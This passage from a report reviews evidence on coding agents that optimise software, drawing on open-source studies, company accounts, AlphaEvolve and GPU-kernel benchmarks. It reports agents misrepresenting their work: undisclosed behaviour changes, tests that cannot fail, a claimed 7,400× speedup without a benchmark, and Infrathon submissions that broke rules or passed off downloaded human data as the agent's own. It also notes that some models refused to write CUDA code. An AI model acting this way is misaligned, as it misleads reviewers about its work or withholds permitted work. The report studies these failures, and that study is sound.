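
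### Re-running the merged fixes

In the second experiment, the researchers timed the same 30 merged fixes in which they had found the 14 undisclosed changes in behaviour. They had picked the 30 by hand from 216 that changed a test, choosing ones that were easy to build and measure. That favoured small, self-contained changes, whose gains can easily disappear in practice, so the failure rate may be higher than for merged fixes in general.

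The fixes were measured more thoroughly this time, at three workload sizes, and judged by the results at the largest. A fix counted as successful if it made the code significantly faster, by at least 5%, and the measurement was consistent with any number given in the pull request.

| | Rejected fixes | Merged fixes |
|---|---|---|
| How the researchers chose them | Random draw from fixes that reported a measurement | By hand, from fixes that changed a test |
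| Runs of each version | 3 | 12 at each of three sizes |
| Needed to pass, if the claim had a number | Half of the claimed gain | The claimed number, within measurement error |
| Needed to pass, if it had none | 1.2× | 1.05×, and statistically significant |
| Passed | 6 of 23 | 18 of 30 |
| Faster, but not by enough | 4 | 3 |
| No real gain, or a loss | 13 | 9 |

The table doesn't show that maintainers can tell good fixes from bad ones, because the two experiments had different standards for a pass. A fix with a claimed speedup of 3× and a measured speedup of 2.5× would pass the first experiment but probably not the second, while a 1.1× speedup with no claimed number could pass only the second. Only 10 of the 30 merged fixes had a claimed number, so most had to meet only the 5% threshold. Of the 10 with a claimed number, four reached it, three were faster but fell short of it, and three showed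 no gain or a loss.

The result could also depend on the workload. Eight of the 30 fixes were slower than the old code at one of the three input sizes, and five of the 18 that improved performance did so only on larger inputs. The binary search in java-util sped up lookups among 600 keys but was 9% slower among the four keys in the pull request's test.

The tests submitted with the fixes would not have alerted a maintainer to any missing speedup. In 17 of the 28 cases where those tests could run on the old code, they also passed on it, so passing them doesn't show that the optimisation is present. In another Rsbuild pull request, Copilot added a test that fails if a function takes more than 100 milliseconds to process 100 file paths. The old code took about 0.04 milliseconds, so the function would have to become more than 2,000 times slower to fail the test.

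### Agents and people compared

In October 2026, Peng and colleagues at Purdue University published the largest comparison of agents with human developers. It covers pull requests opened between 24 December 2024 and 1 June 2026 in 2,807 projects, and includes the same agents except Jules. They kept all 1,130 agent pull requests that met their criteria, then selected an equal number of human pull requests from each week so that both groups reflect the same period.

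| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 54.4% | 73.3% |
| Median time to merge | 5 hours | 19 hours |
| Median lines changed | 130.5 | 81 |
| Gave some evidence of the gain | 82.3% | 80.6% |
| Of those, relied mainly on benchmarks | 46.1% | 57.2% |
| Of those, relied mainly on reasoning from the code | 51.4% | 39.3% |

Both groups used nearly the same techniques. Improvements to how programs use memory, including caching, made up a third of each group's fixes, and better algorithms about a fifth. The agents' merge rate counts pull requests that were still open, so it is not directly comparable with Qi and colleagues' 57%.

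Agents caught up with people in their use of benchmarks during the study period. Among pull requests that gave evidence of a performance gain, benchmarks were the main evidence in 31.6% of the agents' and 49.4% of people's in the second quarter of 2025. A year later the figures were 60.1% and 58.7%. Agents may now measure more, or they may have learned to write reports that look like measurements. Peng and colleagues ran none of the code, so they can't tell which. Their smaller pilot study, *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (Peng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), had found one agent claiming a 7,400× speedup without any benchmark code.

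Neither people nor agents give strong evidence for their performance fixes. In both groups, about half of the pull requests that gave evidence contain no performance figure, although the automated search would have missed numbers in screenshots or on linked pages. Drawbacks appear even less often. Of 96 caching or buffering changes that reported a speed gain from benchmarks or profiles, only 17 also reported using more memory.

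The pilot had also found that agents gave evidence much less often than people (45.7% against 63.6%). That comparison was unfair because it set 324 agent pull requests against only 83 by people, and the human ones came from more popular projects. The larger study removes that problem. Its researchers excluded pull requests with visible signs of AI use from the human group, but a developer who used a model without saying so would still count as human. By 2026, this could make agents and people look more alike than they are.

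Merge rates are a particularly poor way to compare the quality of agents' work with people's, because many developers can merge their own pull requests and some agents cannot. Qi and colleagues examined this in five projects that received many pull requests of every kind from both groups between January and June 2025. They ran the same comparison on 358 closed performance fixes from projects that had received some from both:

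| | Agents, five projects | People, five projects | Agents, performance fixes | People, performance fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged | 41% | 80% | 40% | 79% |
| Approved by someone other than the author | 35% | 53% | 24% | 41% |
| Merged once approved | 95% | 96% | 95% | 94% |

Once someone else had approved it, an agent's pull request was as likely to be merged as a person's. Without approval, 61% of the human pull requests in the five projects were merged, mostly by the people who wrote them, compared with 12% of the agents'. At the data company Airbyte, this difference in unapproved merges accounts for almost the whole gap between human and agent merge rates.

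At crewAI, a project for building AI agents, the gap came from approval. Devin proposed deleting two lines that it described as duplicating text in the model's prompt. The only response was an automated review posted from a maintainer's account, and Devin closed the pull request after eight days. Four weeks later, a developer proposed deleting the same two lines. A colleague approved the change within seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes after that. The code therefore can't explain the different outcomes. Nearly all the agent pull requests in the five projects were Devin's, however, and other agents might fare differently.

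Opu, Asaduzzaman and colleagues (2025) found in *How Do Agentic AI Systems Address Performance Optimizations?* that maintainers rejected 36.5% of agents' 1,221 performance pull requests, compared with 22.7% of their other pull requests. Maintainers rejected changes to user interfaces, AI features and performance monitoring most often, and low-level changes such as compiler improvements least often. Codex may explain part of that pattern, since it wrote over 90% of the low-level changes and does well in general. Qi and colleagues classified the fixes by hand, and only one type stood out as less successful. Maintainers merged 40% of the fixes that postponed work until the program needed it, compared with 57% overall.

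The re-runs included no human fixes to compare with the 18 out of 30, but people also make ineffective optimisations. Qi and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Selakovic and Pradel in which 16% of 98 JavaScript optimisations slowed the program on at least one JavaScript engine.

The evidence on whether agents' fixes work is also older than the evidence on how agents report them. The fixes that were re-run are all more than a year old, and Opu and colleagues' data end in August 2025. Only Peng and colleagues' data extend into 2026, ending on 1 June.

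## What companies report from their own systems

A company that runs coding agents on its own software can check whether a fix still helps once real users have it, which was not possible in the studies of open-source projects. Anthropic, Google and Meta all published accounts of such work in 2026. The companies chose what to publish, and Anthropic and Google sell the models that did the work.

### The claude.ai sprint

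Anthropic's engineers spent two weeks of August 2026 speeding up the claude.ai website and the Claude desktop app. They ran the project from one Slack channel, using an internal model that Wang and colleagues describe as roughly comparable to Claude Opus 5.5. Claude found in the usage data that four activities make up 95% of what users do: launching the app, starting a conversation, loading an old one and sending a message. Counting each product separately gave thirteen measurements. The team added code to time each one from the user's action until the result was on the screen.

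The engineers first picked about twenty projects. Claude estimated how many milliseconds each would save, and the team added up the estimates to set its targets. It hit twelve of the thirteen targets by the third day, so the estimates may have been too cautious. One early fix put a working text box on the page before the rest of its code had loaded. Another fetched a conversation as soon as the user's pointer passed over it. The engineers then set new targets and asked Claude what else it could measure and improve.

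The table gives the times at the 75th percentile, in milliseconds, on 13 and 27 August:

| | Chat, web | Chat, desktop | Claude Code, desktop | Claude Cowork, desktop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launching | 3,085 → 550 | 6,310 → 3,328 (whole app) | – | – |
| Starting a conversation | 416 → 273 | 460 → 224 | 837 → 347 | – |
| Loading a conversation | 1,557 → 646 | 1,353 → 488 | 545 → 262 | 2,566 → 728 |
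| Sending a message (work on the user's device only) | 180 → 59 | 140 → 64 | 250 → 52 | 928 → 48 |

The headline figure of 3.1× gives all thirteen measurements equal weight. The four for sending a message exclude the time that Anthropic's servers take, and without those four the geometric mean is about 2.5×. Opening the website takes about two and a half seconds less, while sending a message there takes about an eighth of a second less.

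Claude could work through the night, but timings from real users arrive only after a release, so the team wanted laboratory tests. The team used instruction counts and similar measures that Claude had proposed, because clock times varied too much to use for accepting or rejecting changes automatically.

A lower instruction count is useful only if users also wait less. According to *Claude AI más rápido* (Blanco, 2026), a Spanish-language summary of the project, the team dropped any new laboratory measure that did not track actual running time. It kept the instruction count for the code that arranges a conversation's messages into a tree. A quarter of that code's instructions went on dictionary lookups, and it looked up the same message three times. Claude cut the count by 48%, and the running time fell by 78%. In another function, a 31% cut in instructions reduced the time by 44%. The time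 probably fell further than the count because lookups often have to wait for data from memory.

Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude.ai is about 3x faster after 3,000+ changes* that the team protected its gains with an automatic check, which rejected any later change that pushed these counts back up.

Some of the causes were obscure. Highlighting a finished block of code could freeze the page for about a second if the reply contained an em dash or a curly quotation mark. V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, stores text compactly if it contains only a basic set of characters. A single character outside that set makes V8 store the whole reply in a larger format, which slowed the patterns that colour the code. A twenty-line change fixed the problem. A laboratory test on text with plain punctuation would not have shown it.

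The team merged more than 3,000 changes, or over 200 a day, and at one point had more than 150 Slack threads running at once. An engineer approved every change. The team put risky changes behind feature flags, which are switches that turn new code on or off without a new release, and gave the riskiest ones to Anthropic's employees first. Each flag leaves two versions of the code to maintain, and by the end of the sprint the team had removed more than half of the nearly 200 it had added.

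Wang and colleagues report no customer-facing incident and no rollback. That is a very good record for so many changes, but it may leave out some faults. If employees caught a fault and the team switched the change off with its flag, that might count as neither an incident nor a rollback. The record also can't include changes in behaviour that nobody noticed, like those Qi and colleagues found in merged open-source fixes. At 200 approvals a day, engineers could not have studied each change for long unless many of them shared the work.

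The sprint's record also depends on people having approved the changes. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Ship* (November 2026) describes a product in which Claude itself approves pull requests if a team's policy allows it. The sprint provides no evidence of how safe that is.

### Google's overnight run

In October, Google published the results of a much smaller test on one codebase for the launch of its Gemini 4 Argon model. In *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon*, Weale, Yang and Biernat (2026) had the model work on the Agent Development Kit (ADK), Google's open-source framework for building agents. ADK has about 205,000 lines of code and nearly 17,000 unit tests.

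The prompt asked the agent to make ADK add no noticeable delay to any agent built with it, to keep the public interface unchanged, and to back each change with a test that would catch a later slowdown. It did not mention any slow function. The first run lasted about two hours. The agent wrote a benchmark within seven minutes, then measured and read code for 70 minutes before editing anything. It found two real bottlenecks, and some of its code ended up in the final version.

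The first run also had faults that a maintainer would object to. Despite the prompt, the agent slightly changed the public format of ADK's authentication data. It ran only 216 of the tests and left its benchmark results out of the pull request.

For the second run, Weale and colleagues put the maintainers' guidelines into the repository as short files that the agent could open as needed. They also turned on a setting that keeps the agent working until it meets its goal. The agent ran for 11 hours without supervision. It first measured four workloads, including a 200-step conversation and an application in which 20 agents pass tasks to one another. Three minutes before the end, it found a bug in a cache it had written, and it reran all 16,892 tests before stopping.

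The resulting pull request contained six optimisations across 32 files. The reviewers accepted two and rejected four:

- ADK used to copy a conversation's entire stored history each time it needed some of it. It now selects the events it needs and copies only those.
- Importing ADK used to load code for live video, web servers and other features even for a simple text agent. It now loads them when a program needs them.

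The first change cut by about 40% the time ADK takes to prepare a long in-memory session before sending its first request to a model. The second made importing the package 21% faster. Both figures come from benchmarks, not from applications in use. An agent usually spends far longer waiting for the model's answers, so a user may notice little difference.

The post is partly advertising, and one of its three authors works in developer marketing, but it is informative because Weale and colleagues published their prompts and the number of rejected ideas. Reviewers turned down two thirds of the agent's proposals, even though it had run the whole test suite. They had to read changes to 32 files to find the two optimisations worth keeping.

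### ECO and the small fixes in Google's data centres

Google also runs a system called ECO on the C++ code in its data centres. (An unrelated method of the same name appeared earlier, in connection with the PIE dataset.) ECO makes thousands of changes, which are much smaller than those the ADK agent made. Most of its steps follow a fixed order, and a small team of engineers chooses which kinds of waste to look for.

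*ECO* (2026) explains how Google's system finds slow code. Researchers found about 55,000 past optimisations in the company's code history and grouped them by the type of waste they removed. One common type involves vectors, the standard C++ lists. When a vector outgrows its space, the program has to move it to a larger block of memory, which can happen many times as the list grows. A programmer who knows the final length can avoid the moves with one line that reserves enough space at the start.

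A profiler that samples every program in Google's data centres then shows how much processor time each function uses. ECO concentrates on functions that use between 0.1% and 25% of a program's processor time and skips shared libraries, which engineers have usually optimised already. This leaves more than 10 million candidates. ECO searches them for code that resembles the "before" version of a past optimisation, and a language model writes a similar fix.

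Each fix has to compile and pass every test it could affect. The model then goes through a checklist of common mistakes in its own edit, and the engineers responsible for the code decide whether to accept it. The outcomes for three types of waste show how much this filtering matters:

| | Unnecessary copies | Repeated map lookups | Vectors without reserved space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes generated | 4,959 | 1,421 | 4,035 |
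| Failed automatic checks | 16% | 37% | 20% |
| Rejected by a reviewer | 36% | 47% | 23% |
| Released after discussion | 7% | 10% | 16% |
| Released without discussion | 40% | 5% | 41% |

Reviewers rejected about 40% of the ECO changes that passed the automatic checks. Open-source maintainers rejected a similar share of agents' performance fixes (43%) in the study by Qi and colleagues, though those fixes were usually larger. Some ECO reviewers rejected changes because they disliked the style or preferred to leave the code alone, not because the changes contained mistakes.

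The map changes did worst because they involve rewriting more code. Suppose a program uses a map to record the lowest price it has seen for each product. The old code checks whether the product is in the map. If it isn't, the code stores the new price, and otherwise it stores the lower of the new price and the recorded one. A shorter version skips the check and always stores the lower of the two. But a C++ map creates a missing entry with the value zero, so if a product's first price is £12, the shorter version records £0. Google's researchers list this among the model's mistakes.

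Reviewers also made mistakes. In one case, ECO had correctly removed a repeated map lookup, but the reviewer suggested a different function. Google released the reviewer's version, which greatly increased processor use, and had to roll it back.

Over a year, Google released more than 6,400 ECO changes and rolled back fewer than 0.5% of them. The three types in the table account for around 15 rollbacks among about 4,800 released changes. About two of those rollbacks were among the roughly 220 map changes, a rate closer to 1%. Google rolls back a change only when a person or monitoring tool detects a problem, so the true number of faulty changes could be higher.

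The researchers estimate that the changes saved the equivalent of several hundred thousand processor cores. The estimate comes from Google's profiler, which tracks each change as programs adopt it and checks whether their processor use falls at the same time. Different services adopt a change on different dates, so an unrelated event is less likely to have caused the drop.

Each fix achieves little by itself. On three small test programs, the typical edit from the simplest prompt gave speedups of 1.01×, 1.05× and 1.22×, compared with 3.59×, 1.22× and 1.82× for an expert. The edits came from Gemini Pro 1.0, a very old model, and Google has since moved ECO to newer ones. ECO saves so much because it covers code that no expert would have time to optimise by hand. The researchers estimate that generating 10,000 changes with the model would cost about $3,000 at early 2026 prices. That excludes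 the time spent reviewing the changes, which they consider negligible next to the time Google's engineers already spend reviewing other automated changes.

ECO has already dealt with many of the simple cases. The remaining ones need changes across several files, and the search now produces more false matches, so Google has started using agents to check candidates before the model tries to fix them.

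### Meta's agents and OpenAI's

Google's ECO looks for waste that has been in the code for some time. Meta (2026) explained in April that it also uses agents against new slowdowns. More than 3 billion people use its services, so a 0.1% slowdown can require significant extra power. Its monitoring system, FBDetect, finds thousands of slowdowns a week, some as small as 0.005%, and traces each one to the change that probably caused it.

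When a code change slowed Meta's software, engineers used to undo the change or accept the slowdown. Now an agent looks up the affected functions and the change that caused the slowdown, writes a fix, and asks the engineer who made the change to review it. The agent also has written instructions, called "skills", that record how experienced engineers handle particular problems. Automating the diagnosis can shorten an investigation from about 10 hours to about 30 minutes.

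One of those instructions deals with logging, where a program records what it is doing. If new logging code slows a service down, the agent can have it record a smaller sample of events. This saves power but changes the program's behaviour, because engineers will have fewer records to consult when something goes wrong. Whoever wrote the change has to decide whether the trade is worthwhile.

A second group of agents works on older code. An engineer chooses from a list of possible optimisations, such as storing the results of a function that takes a lot of computing time, and an agent writes the change. The agent checks the new code's syntax and style and whether it addresses the right problem, then puts it in the engineer's editor, ready to apply.

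Meta's efficiency programme has saved hundreds of megawatts of power. In its post, Meta first credits the agents with this saving, but later attributes it to the whole programme and writes that the AI systems "contribute to supporting this effort". It gives no separate figure for the agents and doesn't report how many of their changes engineers rejected or rolled back. This makes the account much weaker evidence than ECO, though it shows that a very large company now relies on agents for this work.

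In *Keeping ChatGPT Fast as AI Development Accelerates*, a talk at a software conference in Boston, Spier (2026) describes agents that OpenAI runs continuously to keep ChatGPT fast. OpenAI uses them because coding agents have sped up releases, so more changes could slow the service down. The talk's summary contains no measurements of how well this works.

### Real users, but no control group

Timings from real users are harder to fake than benchmark scores. An agent can't lower them by recognising a timing script or caching a result that only a benchmark would request twice. It could still lower them by returning out-of-date data or dropping a feature, so the code still needs correctness tests.

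Anthropic's figures compare two dates two weeks apart, and the mix of users, their devices or the load on the servers may have changed in between. Such changes could hardly explain a 5.6× speedup, but they might account for part of a 1.5× one. With feature flags, a company can make a better comparison by giving the new code to a random half of its users and timing both halves over the same days.

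Companies also have more reason to write about projects that went well. Honeycomb, which sells tools for monitoring software, is an exception. As its developers increased the number of pull requests they merged to about 2.5 times the 2024 level, its incidents rose from about 18.5 a quarter to 32 in the first quarter of 2026 and 53 in the second. The pull requests were of every kind, not just optimisations, and Honeycomb may count incidents that Anthropic would not call customer-facing. Still, its experience suggests that most companies should not expect to make 3,000 changes without an incident.

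## Long automated searches on libraries, GPU code and AI systems

Anthropic, Google and Meta make many small changes across very large systems. An agent can also spend hours or weeks on one small program, trying version after version. This has sometimes produced code that outperforms libraries that specialists have tuned for years.

In these searches, a language model writes a variant of the program, and a script builds it, checks its output and times it. The search keeps the best variants and includes some of them in the prompt for the next one. PerfAgent repeats this up to five times, while the agent behind Luu's regex engine continued for a month.

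Small programs suit this method because each attempt takes little time. One machine can try 8,640 variants a day if each takes ten seconds to build, check and time, but only 24 if each takes an hour. The check also has to be strict, because a search through thousands of variants is likely to find one that is fast only because it gives wrong results. Multiplying two matrices has one right answer, apart from rounding, so a script can compare each variant's output with that of a trusted program. It is much harder to write a script that checks whether a whole website still works.

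### AlphaEvolve, step by step

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is the best-known system of this kind. In *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), one of the examples is a matrix multiplication routine used to train Google's Gemini models. The chip splits large matrices into blocks called tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices, the chip's memory and the surrounding code. Google's engineers had written a rule for choosing the size, and AlphaEvolve searched for a better one:

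1. An engineer marks the code that AlphaEvolve may change and supplies a function that scores any version of it. Here the score was the routine's running time on TPUs, Google's AI chips, for matrix shapes collected from real use.
2. AlphaEvolve picks an earlier version from its database, along with a few other good ones for inspiration, and puts them in a prompt with their scores.
3. A language model proposes an edit. The 2025 system used Gemini 2.0 Flash to produce many ideas quickly and the larger Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones.
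4. AlphaEvolve applies the edit and scores the result. It can run easy tests first, so that bad versions fail early.
5. The new version goes into the database with its score, and the loop starts again.

According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies AlphaEvolve to calculations on encrypted data, the database balances speed against variety in features such as program length. If it kept only the fastest version, the search could get stuck refining one idea.

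AlphaEvolve's new rule made the routine 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. By Amdahl's law, the routine must have taken up about 5% of the training time. The search used half of the matrix shapes, and Google tested the rule on the other half to see whether it worked more generally.

Google's other examples also had safeguards against wrong answers. FlashAttention, in the table, is a fast method for computing attention, the step in which a language model calculates how much weight to give each earlier part of a text.

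| What AlphaEvolve changed | Reported gain | What guarded correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for choosing tile sizes | Routine 23% faster | The rule affects only how the work is split |
| Compiled FlashAttention code for GPUs | 32% faster, and 15% for the steps around it | Comparison with the old code on random inputs, then a check by experts |
| Rule for assigning jobs to data-centre machines | Recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity | The rule only ranks machines that can already run the job |
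| Part of a TPU circuit | Unnecessary bits removed | Verification by chip designers |

Google tested the job-assignment rule on recent workloads that the search had not seen, and measurements after release agreed with the simulator. The circuit change mattered less because a later step in chip design independently found the same saving. Google's figures for the engineering time saved are rough. Novikov and colleagues write that the time needed to tune the matrix routine fell from several months to days, whereas *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Google DeepMind's public announcement, reports that tuning had previously taken weeks.

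A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing TPUs. The system had found better rules for deciding which data to discard from a cache in two days, work that had previously taken people months. It had also cut the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage by 20%.

Google made AlphaEvolve available to all its cloud customers in July. The announcement, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026), advertises the product with results from customers Google chose. The payments company Klarna reports doubling the throughput of a training pipeline after trying nearly 6,000 candidates in three weeks, and JetBrains, which makes programming tools, reports gains of 15–20%.

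Setting up a search may also take longer than running it. Novikov and colleagues say AlphaEvolve's main limitation is that it needs an automatic score. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that experts spent many months working out which constraints and scores would lead it to valid solutions. Running time is easier to score than most mathematical goals, but someone still has to choose the inputs and decide what the program must not change.

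### GPU kernels and CUDA Agent

Many of these searches work on GPU kernels, small programs like the ones Shah and Shrestha checked. A GPU performs the same operation on thousands of pieces of data at once, and a good kernel keeps the GPU busy by moving data efficiently between its different kinds of memory. Programmers usually write kernels for Nvidia's chips in CUDA, the company's programming platform.

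KernelBench, introduced by Ouyang, Guo and colleagues in 2025, is the standard test of whether language models can write GPU kernels. In each of its 250 tasks, the model gets working code that uses the AI library PyTorch and must write a kernel that produces the same results faster. According to *Kevin* (2025), the 100 Level 1 tasks are single operations, such as a matrix multiplication. The 100 Level 2 tasks are sequences of operations that a kernel can fuse into one, which avoids writing intermediate results to the GPU's slower main memory. Level 3 has 50 harder tasks.

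The strongest KernelBench results in early 2026 came from a model trained specifically to write kernels. *CUDA Agent* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained ByteDance's Seed1.6 model with reinforcement learning on 6,000 new tasks, most of them made by combining up to five PyTorch operations. The training set excluded tasks that closely resembled those in KernelBench. The agent could profile, edit and re-run its code for up to 200 turns.

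The reward was −1 for a wrong kernel and 1 for a correct one. It rose to 2 if a correct kernel was more than 5% faster than ordinary PyTorch, and to 3 if it was also more than 5% faster than torch.compile, PyTorch's automatic optimiser. Like RLPF's scaling, these fixed steps kept a few very large speedups from dominating the training. To guard against faked speedups, the researchers barred the agent from editing the test scripts, searching the web or calling PyTorch's own routines instead of writing a kernel.

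| Model | Correct kernels | Faster than torch.compile | Geometric mean speedup over torch.compile | Faster than torch.compile on Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA Agent | 98.8% | 96.8% | 2.11× | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.2% | 66.4% | 1.46× | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91.2% | 69.6% | 1.42× | 52% |
| Seed1.6, before training | 74.0% | 27.2% | 0.69× | 2% |
| GLM 4.6 | 75.6% | 19.2% | 0.57× | 10% |
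| Kimi K2 | 66.8% | 22.8% | 0.66× | 6% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly higher figures for CUDA Agent than its results table (92% versus 90% on Level 3, for example). The comparison omits OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.1 and 5.2 because they refused requests to write CUDA code. The other general-purpose models date from 2025, and newer ones may have narrowed the gap with CUDA Agent without special training.

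The tests compared each kernel with the PyTorch version on five random inputs. Shah and Shrestha found many faulty kernels that a similar test had accepted, so the true share of correct kernels may be below 98.8%.

### Competing with hand-tuned libraries

Beating torch.compile is easier than beating a kernel that specialists have tuned by hand. In 2026, several groups tried to beat hand-tuned kernels, with mixed results.

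*Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) describes KernelSeek, an agent that wrote a replacement for FlashAttention-3, a widely used attention kernel for Nvidia's Hopper chips. Overall, the new kernel ran 1.16× as fast as the original, and it was at least as fast in 135 of 182 scenarios. But in one common type of calculation with low-precision numbers, it ran at 0.67× the original's speed. Someone would also have to maintain its 3,600 lines of low-level code.

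*Evolving Agent Teams* (2026) reports a 1.71× speedup on the default workload of Flash-KMeans, a recent expert-written program for grouping similar data. The agents started from the experts' source code, so the speedup partly builds on the experts' ideas. They rewrote the main kernel from Triton, a higher-level language, into CUDA, which gives more control over the chip. On an attention task, with $800 to spend on the model, the same system reached only about 0.7× the speed of the kernel in FlashInfer, a library that companies use to run language models.

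*CAKE* (2026) started from one of FlashInfer's kernels and produced a family of variants that took 18–23% less time across 35 input shapes. At Meta, *KernelEvolve* (2025) mostly found speedups between 1.2× and 2× in one case study, and its developers estimate that it cut the work from weeks to hours.

Searches can also improve libraries that run on CPUs. SkyPilot, which makes software for running jobs on cloud machines, had an agent work on llama.cpp for about three hours. The agent first read papers and the code of competing projects. It kept five changes from more than 30 experiments, and text generation became 15% faster on x86 CPUs and 5% faster on ARM. The agent got several of its ideas from GPU versions of the code, which already combined operations that the CPU version ran separately.

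### Infrathon: a day on one problem

Most of these results come from people testing their own systems on problems they chose. *Infrathon* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the same 25 tasks, each to optimise software for training or running AI models. Eleven tasks involve a single calculation or data transfer, and the agent has 12 hours for each. Five involve one component and nine involve a complete training or serving system, with 24 hours for each. The 150 runs used more than 10,000 GPU-hours.

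The agent works with a set of public tests and submits versions as it goes. Another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, checks each submission for broken rules and faked gains. Accepted submissions then run on private tests. Most speed scores have no upper limit, so an agent can keep raising its score after it beats the human version. An agent's result is its best valid private score within the time limit.

| Model | Tasks won | Mean rank score |
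|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 17 | 91.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6 | 75.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1 | 54.4 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 1 | 40.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0 | 30.4 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 | 8.0 |

The rank scores run from 100 for first place to 0 for last, so they show the order of the models but not the size of the gaps between them. Claude Opus 5.5 ran in Claude Code and the other models ran in Codex, so the ranking partly reflects differences in agent software. The agents also see their private scores, so they can tune later submissions to the private tests, although a limit on submissions makes this harder.

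When an AI model generates video, it stores information about earlier frames in a "KV cache", which can take up a lot of memory. A codec designed by researchers compressed this cache by an average of 6.82×. In 24 hours, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote one that compressed it by 19.86×, and the resulting video was closer to the video generated without compression. The researchers' codec groups similar data and then rounds the remaining differences one value at a time. Claude's codec first transforms those differences to expose patterns shared by many values, then stores common values in fewer bits. The task scored compression and video quality, so the result doesn't show that the codec made generation faster.

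In 135 of the 150 runs, the agent improved its best score in the second half of its time. The typical gain was about 3%, but in 33 runs it was more than 10%. Qwen's score on the codec task stayed at 6.05 for almost seven hours before it jumped to 8.58.

Hu and colleagues also compared one long run with four runs of a quarter the length, using two models on six tasks. The best of the four short runs reached 103% of the long run's score on single calculations and 97% on components, but only 77% on whole systems. In each new run the agent has to understand the program from scratch, which takes longer for a complete system than for a small program. Several short attempts also beat one long one on GSO in 2025, but agents often stopped early on that benchmark, whereas Infrathon prompts an agent to continue if it tries to stop early.

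Those prompts helped in three runs that Hu and colleagues examined. GLM's score rose by 25% after it had declared the task complete, DeepSeek's by 14% and GPT-6 Astra's by 7%.

Some agents measured the wrong code. Qwen compared 20 versions of a kernel, but every trial ran the same stored copy. It found the mistake, cleared the copy and repeated the comparison. GLM edited one function while its tests timed another with the same name.

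Other submissions broke the rules and still passed the public tests. One task requires the program to round numbers before adding them, but Claude and DeepSeek rounded afterward, and the difference was well within the tests' tolerance. On the codec task, Claude at first downloaded the human codec's data from the internet and submitted it as its own. The checking model rejected these submissions, but Hu and colleagues don't report how many violations it missed.

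### Woolf's Rust experiment

An individual can run a search like this with an ordinary coding agent. In September 2026 the data scientist Max Woolf published *Writing Rust code that's faster than state-of-the-art libraries*, with the prompts and benchmark results. Woolf had spent months asking successive models to write and speed up Rust code. The resulting code was faster than leading libraries, with cumulative speedups of 2× to 20× depending on the type of program.

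One of the first targets was UMAP, an algorithm that turns complicated data into a map with similar items close together. Woolf told Claude Opus 4.5 to keep working until the code was "as fast as it can be". It adjusted a few settings, gained little and stopped. A more specific prompt worked much better. It included these constraints:

- Measure the existing speed before changing anything.
- Make every processor benchmark at least 1.2× as fast as that.
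- Change only the library, never the benchmarks.
- Avoid "unsafe" Rust code, for which the compiler relaxes some of its memory checks.
- Repeat until the speed stops improving and the ideas run out.

The agent reached the 1.2× target and kept going. Woolf had also asked for benchmarks on inputs of several sizes, up to 100,000 rows of 768 numbers, because a change that speeds up code on small inputs can slow it down on large ones. The benchmarking tool, criterion, reported whether each difference was larger than the noise.

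These constraints prevent some common problems, but others remain. The agent optimised the code for benchmarks it had written itself, and the prompt didn't mention hidden inputs, so the code could be overfitted, as Luu's regex engine was. UMAP is also an approximate algorithm, so a faster version could produce a worse map, and the prompt set no target for the map's quality.

Woolf found that newer models produced better optimisations, but the 2× to 20× range combines gains from several models, so it doesn't show how much each model would have improved the code from the same starting point.

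### The same task for every new model

A fixed task gives a clearer picture of progress. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives two results and an estimate for people:

| Date | Who did the task | Speedup over the starting code |
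|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | About 3× on average |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | About 52× on average |
| – | A skilled human researcher | 4×, after four to eight hours |

In eleven months, the average speedup became about 17 times as large. This is stronger evidence of improvement than most benchmark scores, because the starting code and the goal stayed the same and scores can rise past expert level. But the result comes from a single task that Anthropic ran on its own models, and better agent software or more computing time may also have contributed. Cui and Ma found shortcuts behind some of the implausibly large speedups in their benchmark, so it would help if outsiders read the fastest solutions.

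The human figure is only the time a person would need to reach a 4× speedup, so we can't infer from it how much speedup a person could achieve in a week. A 52× speedup might take a person days, or it might depend on ideas that few people would have.

Anthropic also tests its models on other fixed tasks. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, Anthropic's safety and capability report for that model, lists a group of six that includes writing kernels, training a language model and building a new compiler. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, reports that the model completed two of three AI research tasks that would take a person more than 40 hours.

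In all these tests, a person has already chosen the goal and how to measure it. An engineer with a slow application has to choose a goal before a search can begin, and Anthropic writes that Claude still lags well behind people at this.

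## What faster fixing means for software reliability

Coding agents can make a live service more reliable by fixing slowdowns that might have grown into outages. But they also increase the number of changes made to the service, and changes cause most outages.

### Why a slow service is close to failing

Suppose a single server handles requests one at a time. On average, 100 requests arrive each second, at random moments, and each needs 8 milliseconds of work. Although the server is busy only 80% of the time, requests sometimes arrive close together and have to queue.

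A new request waits for the requests ahead of it and then for its own work. If L requests are already there on average and each needs S seconds of work, the mean response time is R = S + L × S. (This assumes that the amount of work varies according to an exponential distribution, the standard textbook choice.) L is also the arrival rate multiplied by the time each request stays, so L = 100 × R. Combining the two gives

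R = S / (1 − 100 × S)

| Mean work per request | Server busy | Mean number of requests present | Mean response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 ms | 40% | 0.7 | 7 ms |
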